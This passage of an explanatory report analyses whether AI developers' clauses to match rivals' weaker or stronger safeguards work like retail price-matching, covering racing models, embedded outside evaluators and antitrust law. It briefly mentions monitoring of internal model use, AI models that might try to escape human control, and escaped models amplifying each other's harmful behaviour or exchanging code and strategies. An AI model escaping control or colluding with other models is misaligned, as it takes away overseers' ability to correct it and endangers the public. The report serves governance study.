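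Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. If one country accelerates, the other accelerates permanently from the next round, and their chances of winning are then equal again. With the numbers above, and no income before AGI arrives, a country gains by accelerating first only if AGI has more than about a 63% chance of arriving before the other country responds. Restraint would be harder to sustain if the first country kept its head start.

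In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) do allow a head start to last. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A firm that gets ahead of safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. Firms that have been moving at the speed of safety research can each threaten to race permanently if the other speeds up. When the risk of disaster is not too high, this threat can sustain restraint only if both firms do better by holding back together than by racing together.

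For example, suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that develops at top speed increases its own profits by 40% a year and reduces its rival's by 20%. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year, compared with 10% if both keep to the speed of safety research. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, and both firms prefer to race if the risk of disaster while racing is below 10% a year. Above 10%, the threat can keep them from racing if each can see what the other is doing.

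A firm that can develop a model in secret builds up a lead before its rival responds. With these numbers, a year of secret racing would put it six months of full-speed development ahead, and it would keep that lead even if its rival then raced too. The firms can tolerate much longer secrecy when the risk is higher. If they discount future profits at 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that they can sustain restraint despite about six months of secrecy when the risk is 11% a year, and about three years when it is 15%. Above 20%, they can sustain restraint however long the secrecy lasts, because racing would be too dangerous even for a firm with a lead.

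Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as METR, could shorten the secret period by tracking models inside the companies. They also note that restraint would be easier if firms counted harm to the rest of society as their own loss. This is compatible with the earlier point that concern for the public makes a developer's threat to match less believable. Each firm is less tempted to go first when both have this concern. If only one has it, the other can take advantage of that firm.

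Gan's model includes a more complete way to remove a company's lead. If every company immediately published its findings about how to make AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they did publish.

All of this matters less if being first is worth less than developers think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer that expected rivals to catch up within a few months would have less to gain from weakening its safeguards to be first.

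### What does the public gain from matching?

A price-matching guarantee harms buyers when it deters price cuts, because prices stay high. If Ash cuts its price anyway, buyers pay less at both stores. A clause that lets a developer match a rival's weaker safeguards has the opposite effects on the public. It does good if it deters Maple from weakening its safeguards. If Maple weakens them anyway, Larch adds to the harm by weakening its own.

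Such a clause helps the public only if it deters enough. Suppose Larch could either promise to keep its safeguards strong whatever Maple does, or adopt a clause under which it always matches Maple. Without the clause, Maple has a 40% chance of weakening its safeguards, which would cause harm of 100 to the public, so the expected harm is 40. With the clause, Larch would weaken its safeguards too if Maple did. If that doubled the harm to 200, the clause would lower the expected harm only if it cut the chance of Maple going first by more than half, to below 20%.

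The requirement is easier to meet if a second weak developer adds less harm than the first:

| Harm added when Larch matches, compared with harm from Maple alone | The clause must reduce the chance of a first cut by |
|---|---|
| None | Any amount |
| Half as much | More than 33% |
| The same | More than 50% |
| Twice as much | More than 67% |

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival reduces the harm that matching adds. If Maple considered weakening its filter to stop only 50% of dangerous requests, Larch could deter it by being ready to lower its own from 99% to about 60%. If harm rises in proportion to the requests that get through, Larch's cut would add about 80% to the harm from Maple's. The clause would then have to reduce the chance of a first cut by about 44% to keep expected harm from rising.

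These figures assume that Larch would have kept its safeguards strong without the clause, but it might have matched Maple anyway. Suppose the chance that Larch matches fully is 70% without a clause and 85% with one, and that a full match doubles the harm. Maple's weakening would then lead to average harm of 170 without the clause and 185 with it, so the clause would help the public if it reduced the chance of a first cut by more than about 8%. That is a much smaller reduction than the earlier figures require, but the clause also has much less effect on what Maple expects Larch to do.

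Nobody has measured how much any published clause changes the chance that a rival will weaken its safeguards. A promise to match a rival's stronger safeguards is safer for the public, because keeping it means strengthening safeguards, which would reduce harm even if the promise had no influence on rivals.

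## Can safeguards be matched as quickly and exactly as prices?

To get a price match at Best Buy, a shopper points to a competitor's price, a single number that the store can look up for itself. An AI developer that wanted to match a rival's safeguards would have no such number. Safeguards include filters, monitoring, security around the model's weights and care in training, and a company can be ahead of its rival on one and behind on another.

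Suppose Maple's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but an ordinary criminal gang could steal Maple's model. Larch's filter stops 90%, but only a state could steal Larch's model. Which developer has the stronger safeguards depends on whether misuse or theft is the bigger worry. OpenAI's clause narrows the comparison to one area of capability, such as biological weapons, but that doesn't settle the question, because either weakness could help someone build the same weapon.

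Rivals can also observe some safeguards much more easily than others. Anyone with an account can find out roughly what a model refuses to do. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model inside the company. A developer that expected rivals to match whatever they could see would do best to keep its filters and save money on internal monitoring.

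Customers cannot invoke OpenAI's clause, so OpenAI has to do the checking itself. A shopper can claim a price match in a few minutes, but an AI developer has to investigate another company.

Williams and colleagues divide that investigation into three judgments. The developer must decide whether the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would raise the total risk. They note that no company's framework explains how the company would make these judgments.

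### Has the rival's model passed a threshold?

Developers find it hard to tell which safeguards even their own models need. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

More access doesn't always settle the question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and much other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an evaluator with internal data can't be more definite than that about the threshold, a competitor without such data will struggle to "rigorously confirm" anything.

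A competitor would have to rely mostly on what the company publishes. Williams and colleagues warn that such statements may be incomplete, rest on tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate what a model can do. A developer that believed an exaggerated claim could relax its safeguards in response to a danger that didn't exist.

Statements can also err in the other direction. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic conceded in the private version of the report that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

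### Are its safeguards weaker?

Companies keep some safeguards secret because a detailed description of a filter would help people get around it. Watching how a model behaves doesn't reveal everything the company did before releasing it. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

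Competitors can learn more if they cooperate. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's description of the tests as long interactions in simulated, high-stakes situations. Such tests show how a model behaves, but not how well its developer guards the weights. A company that planned to weaken its safeguards could also decline to take part.

Mistakes about a rival's safeguards weaken the deterrent as well as causing bad decisions. In the earlier model, Maple earned 40 if both developers had strong safeguards, 62 if only Maple weakened its own, 34 if both did and 12 if only Larch did. Now suppose Larch sometimes misses a real cut and sometimes responds to one that never happened:

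| Chance that Larch matches a real cut | Chance that Larch "matches" when Maple has stayed strong | Maple expects from staying strong | Maple expects from weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 40 | 36.8 |
| 90% | 20% | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| 70% | 2% | 39.4 | 42.4 |

Maple keeps its safeguards strong when there are no false alarms, but does better by weakening them when the chance of a false alarm is 20%, because staying strong no longer protects it from being undercut. Larch could demand better proof before responding, as in the last row, but it would then miss so many real cuts to safeguards that Maple would again do better by weakening its own. A store rarely faces this choice, because checking a price is easy and the result is almost always right.

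False alarms could also outnumber real ones if weak safeguards are uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 rival models have weak safeguards, and a developer identifies nine of them but wrongly suspects 20% of the other 90. It would suspect 27 models, 18 of them wrongly.

### Would relaxing one's own safeguards add to the risk?

A store that matches a price doesn't have to work out what the match will do to the rest of the market. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards responsibly does. Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when the two models are equally capable:

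- Attackers know about the rival's weaker model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon. Larch's model has a strong filter and Maple's has none. If 60 of them know about Maple's model and 45 of those manage to switch to it, Larch's filter still stops the other 55. If Larch removed the filter, all 100 could get help.

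Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions. Attackers may not hear about a model's dangerous capabilities, and they may lack the computing power or skill to run a model that they have to download and host themselves. Williams and colleagues also think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because two models often have different strengths.

Accidents depend more on how many people use a model than on which model has the weakest safeguards. Someone in a mental health crisis doesn't go looking for the least protected chatbot. If Maple had 20 million users and Larch had 80 million, and Larch matched Maple's weaker safeguards, the number of people exposed would rise from 20 million to 100 million. Matching therefore does the most harm when a large company follows a small one.

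The case for relaxing safeguards is weakest for loss of control, where the risks from two models are likely to add up. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies.

### Two ways for standards to slip

The marginal-risk argument works in some cases. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models that are less secure. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a spy gains little by stealing one, and the company could spend its security money on something more useful. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice appears to permit this comparison with open models for security, but is less clear about other safeguards.

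One problem is that every developer can make the same argument at once. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who got cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine operator could argue that its carelessness made no difference, because the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

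A developer also has an interest in reaching a particular answer. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that using Anthropic's old exception would have given the company an incentive to claim it added little risk even when it added a lot. They think dropping the promise to pause was better than keeping it on those terms, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

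Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. The first is a sudden decline after a single defection, which the threat of matching is supposed to deter. But such a decline could also start by mistake. Larch might wrongly conclude that Maple's safeguards are weak and relax its own to match. Maple would then correctly see that Larch's were weak and follow. The threat of matching couldn't prevent this decline, because neither developer set out to undercut the other.

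The second way is gradual, and it can happen even if every assessment is accurate. Suppose six companies take turns relaxing a safeguard, and each raises the total risk by 4%, which it considers small. After one round the total has risen by 27%, and after two rounds by 60%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this "risk creep".

Measuring from a fixed starting point, such as the models available in 2023, would make the total increase in risk visible, as would a stated limit on how much risk a company will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on whether they set such a limit, and all scored below 25%.

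Developers outside any matching arrangement make both kinds of erosion more likely. Some have no safety framework, and therefore no published rule about competitors' safeguards. A developer that gives its model away may have few paying customers to lose, so the threat of a match hardly affects it. Its weak safeguards could also give OpenAI a permanent reason to relax its own. Other companies would then have less reason to keep their safeguards strong, since OpenAI might lower its safeguards whatever they did. Best Buy avoids this problem by choosing which competitors to match. Amodei instead wants the US government to pursue coordination with China on AI safety.

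### Delay and irreversible harm

Confirming that a rival has weakened its safeguards takes time, and the rival benefits in the meantime. METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 16 weeks later. In the earlier model, weakening became profitable for Maple if Larch took more than about 11 weeks to match. Later reviews may be faster now that METR has staff inside Anthropic, but a competitor without such access would probably need longer.

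The response may also be slow. Larch could loosen a filter within a day, but if Maple had gained its advantage by skipping two months of safety work on a new model, Larch could catch up only by doing the same on its next model.

A store that matches a forged advertisement loses a few dollars, so it can match quickly and accept occasional mistakes. Mistakenly matching a rival's AI safeguards could do permanent damage. A responsible developer would therefore want to be sure first, but the more carefully it checks, the longer its rival can profit before the match.

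Prices are also easy to reverse. If Ash and Birch spend six months at $35, they lose six months of profit and can then return to $60. Some safeguards are similar. A developer can switch a filter back on, although it can't take back the help its model gave while the filter was off. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Weak security can have the same result without the developer choosing it. Suppose relaxed security gives thieves a 2% chance of stealing a model each month. After six months, there is an 11% chance that they have it. Improving security then would not get a stolen model back, though it would protect the next one.

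Temporary matching is less useful as a punishment when it can cause irreversible harm. A seller can punish a rival with a short price war and then return to high prices, but a developer that relaxed its safeguards for six months to punish a rival might cause a disaster that outlasted the dispute. Safety rules in other industries improved partly because people learned from accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that some AI accidents could be too large to allow this.

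Upward matching is easier to try. Like Hay's gas station with its price increase, a developer can strengthen its safeguards, see whether others do the same, and relax them later if necessary. It might lose some weeks of progress, but the stronger safeguards would not have put anyone at risk.

### What could evaluators inside the companies change?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes him as calling this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR such access, and that it cannot veto their conclusions.

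OpenAI's response shows how inexact upward matching can be. Altman quickly promised the same level of access (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from other researchers.

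The published terms vary considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Selected models and evaluations, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Length of first project | Not specified | Four months | Six weeks |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and must formally confirm anything that rests only on talks with employees | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

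Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both explain that the evaluators can publicly describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research can also disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm a finding.

To use its clause, OpenAI would need to know whether a rival's safeguards were comparable to its own, but not how they worked. Evaluators could help with matching by reporting their conclusion without the details. METR has done something similar for risk assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included non-public information only if the companies had approved it.

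METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle judge both against one standard. That would make matching faster and reduce false alarms, and it could help Anthropic find the "strong evidence" about competitors that its promises to match upward require. But the assessments the companies have announced mostly concern how models behave and how much AI speeds up research, rather than whether two companies' safeguards are equally strong.

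Competitors would also have to take such a verdict largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Those redactions concerned the speed of research, but a company could have the same reason to hide details of its safeguards.

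Gyges doubts that METR deserves this trust. He argues that it has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The first two problems might shrink as more organizations take part. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

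The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a particularly large gap. If OpenAI weakened the monitoring of a model it used only for its own research, Transluce could not tell the public or OpenAI's competitors. It could still tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full findings.

A more basic problem, described by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Even with complete access, evaluators would still need a common definition of "comparable" safeguards before they could tell one company that another's had fallen short.

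Evaluators' access can also end. A company planning to weaken its safeguards could wait until a six-week project was over, or decline to renew it. Competitors would at least notice that the evaluators had left, and might reasonably become suspicious.

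## Would competition law treat the matching of safeguards as collusion?

If AI developers keep their safeguards strong because each expects the others to match any cut, the result resembles tacit collusion and could cause them problems under competition law. A developer that adopts a matching clause on its own probably runs little risk under American antitrust law, but developers that agree to slow down together could break the law even if safety is their only motive.

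### The Ethyl case

In 1979, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against the real Ethyl and DuPont and the two other American makers of antiknock compound, PPG and Nalco. The FTC did not allege that the companies had agreed with each other. The FTC (1983) decided that they had reduced competition through practices each had adopted independently.

All four sold at a delivered price, which included transport, so competitors had a single number to compare. Ethyl and DuPont gave customers more notice of price increases than the 30 days in their contracts, so rivals had longer to follow. They also used most-favored-customer clauses. The complaint did not cover the meet-or-release clause that Salop reproduces, so the case concerned practices closely related to price matching, not price matching itself.

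In February 1984, the Second Circuit set aside the FTC's order in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* It held that the FTC can't condemn a practice as unfair just because it makes it easier for a few sellers to keep prices high. If the sellers have no agreement and haven't acted in a predatory or exclusionary way, the FTC must show that the practice had an anticompetitive purpose or that the seller had no legitimate business reason of its own for it.

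The FTC could show neither. Ethyl had begun the practices while it was still the only producer, before 1948, so it had no competitor to collude with. The evidence of harm was also weak. Quimbee's *Ethyl Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a summary for law students, notes that Nalco and PPG had offered discounts in the 1970s, and that Ethyl and DuPont had responded with free services and flexible billing.

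Salop had argued that a facilitating practice has the same economic effect whatever the reason for it, but after this ruling the outcome of a case can depend on that reason. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it is a better guide to what enforcers must prove than the turbine-generator case, which GE and Westinghouse settled without a trial.

### Other ways to attack a price-matching guarantee

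Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In a 1997 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the economist Aaron Edlin argued that antitrust law could reach price matching because a guarantee is itself a contract between the store and its customer. If Ash's guarantee kept Birch from cutting its price, a court could find that the guarantee restrained trade without finding that Ash and Birch had agreed on anything. American courts appear not to have taken up the idea. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the guarantee raised prices, which is hard to do outside a laboratory.

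American law also has a "meeting competition" defense, which sounds like a meeting-competition clause but concerns price discrimination. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 limits when a seller can charge competing businesses different prices for the same goods. A manufacturer that charges one wholesaler $60 and another $55 can defend itself by showing that it offered the lower price in good faith to meet a competitor's. The defense doesn't settle whether a standing promise to match every discount keeps prices high.

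European law prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices," in which companies knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. Courts have generally looked for two-way contact, or at least a sign that one company accepted what another proposed. Under that approach, a guarantee that Shell adopted alone would be lawful.

A legal scholar argued in 2025 that this reading is too narrow, and that one company's guarantee can be enough coordination if it leads rivals to change their prices. Under this approach, the authorities would order only that company to stop, and its rivals would remain free to set their own prices.

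The argument draws on a comparison with hotel booking sites. If a site makes hotels promise not to charge less elsewhere, other sites gain little by lowering their commissions, because the hotels can't pass on the saving. The harm is much like that of a price-matching guarantee, but European authorities can act against the promise because the hotel has agreed to it. European courts have not adopted the broader reading.

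### A clause that one developer adopts alone

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers an AI company that pauses development on its own. He finds little antitrust risk, because the company has made no agreement with a competitor. He also points out that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone as a violation of Section 1.

The same reasoning should protect a developer that writes a matching clause into its own safety framework. Edlin's argument wouldn't help a plaintiff, because OpenAI's clause gives customers no right to claim anything and so isn't a contract with them. The FTC can act without an agreement, but under the Ethyl ruling it would need evidence about OpenAI's purpose or reasons. OpenAI could reply with the marginal-risk argument, which is disputable but offers a reason other than limiting competition.

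A matching clause would be most open to an antitrust objection when it deterred a company from cutting safeguards. Suppose Maple could release a better model in March by skipping two months of safety work, but waits until May because it expects Larch would skip the work too. Maple's customers go without the better model for two months. If both companies skip the work instead, their customers get new models sooner. A competition lawyer would find little to object to in that outcome, though the public would be in more danger.

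### Public calls for others to slow down

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

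A public call is not by itself an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that petition the government together. But competitors can accept an invitation in public. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that companies can conspire by knowingly joining a plan that someone has proposed to all of them, even without agreeing directly with each other.

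Inviting a competitor to collude can be legally risky even if the competitor doesn't accept. In 2006, the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The FTC alleged that Valassis had used a call with stock analysts to offer its only competitor terms for ending a price war.

The subscribers have a public proposal and three public replies, but they have difficulty showing that the companies agreed to do anything in particular. Four executives can all think development should slow down while each company still chooses its own pace. The companies can also give separate security reasons for most of their delays in 2026. The subscribers would have a much stronger case if they had evidence that one company had promised to wait if another did.

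The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. If a future model is delayed, they still have the service they already had, so they would need to estimate how much better it would have become without the delay. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions by early December 2026.

### Agreements on safeguards or pace

Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, meaning they don't examine its actual effects or the reasons for it. If Ash and Birch agreed to sell only 40 units between them, the price would rise to $60, just as if they had fixed the price at that level. A joint pause would limit the supply of new AI models in a similar way.

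Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They have applied this more lenient test to sports leagues, whose teams can't produce a game without agreeing on its rules. AI developers could argue that they need common safety rules for a similar reason, but companies have been selling AI models for years without such an agreement.

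Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for "coordinated pausing". When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
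| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the defense |
| The law requires the pause | None |

METR could be the common auditor for Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company appears to have promised to pause if METR finds a problem at the other.

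An agreement on safeguards is easier to defend than an agreement on the pace of development. For example, developers could ask a standards organization to write a common test for biological weapons risk. American law applies the rule of reason to such organizations when they develop standards. But if the test delayed every new model by six months, a plaintiff could argue that it was really a limit on output.

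In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead explains that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but that the other company would presumably have to consent to the help. Once it consented, a court might see an agreement between competitors to limit output.

This is a problem for the conditional commitments that Kalai and colleagues describe, because the arrangements most likely to work generally carry the most legal risk. If Larch and Maple exchanged such promises, they would deter each other more reliably than OpenAI's clause does, but they would also come much closer to making a contract.

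### Is safety a defense?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effects on competition, not whether competition is good. It added that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, because so many products can be dangerous.

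AI developers would face the same objection if they argued that competition made them careless. They could argue instead that an agreement improved competition, for example by giving business customers a reliable way to compare how often models delete files by mistake. That argument is weaker for safeguards that mostly protect people who aren't customers, because protecting them is harder to count as a benefit to competition.

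European law has an explicit exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Developers would again have to explain how their own customers gained.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in the September essay. He wrote that the government didn't need to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work.

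Altman is right about much of the safety work. A company can strengthen its own filters, delay its own model or admit outside evaluators without any agreement with a competitor. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Amodei's caution makes more sense for a binding joint pause, though.

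Fear of a lawsuit can prevent cooperation that a court would have allowed. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, the companies could owe $180 million. A company's lawyers may well advise against a joint project that brings no direct profit if it carries even a small risk of such a bill. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones.

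Such caution would also make safeguards harder to match. Anthropic's promises to match upward require "strong evidence", and the quickest way to get it might be to ask competitors, but Anthropic's lawyers could forbid that conversation.

The opposing worry is that companies will use safety as an excuse to avoid competing. Suppose three leading developers each planned to spend $10 billion this year on training a new model. If they agree to wait a year, each delays that spending while customers keep paying for the old models, and none falls behind the others. They would have reason to agree to this even if the new models were perfectly safe.

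A common standard can also keep out newcomers. Safety tests that cost $50 million would be a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but they could use up half the money of a startup that had raised $100 million. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

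The companies may also want more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes how AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

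In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and feared that if safety could justify less competition, companies would soon offer many other social goals as excuses. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep it safe.

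The agencies could provide guidance without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department can review a specific proposal and state in a business review letter whether it expects to challenge the proposal. The Justice Department and the FTC are also updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July. They withdrew the previous version, issued in 2000, in December 2024. Ferguson voted against that withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

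Guidance would help most with joint testing, shared accident reports and common standards. It would give less protection to a joint pause, because guidance doesn't bind the courts or stop subscribers from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

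Felstead proposes that Congress extend that law to output limits that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, under a public process with a time limit and outside review. These conditions would make it harder for companies to pass off an ordinary cartel as a safety measure. Congress could also avoid the problem by making the pause mandatory.
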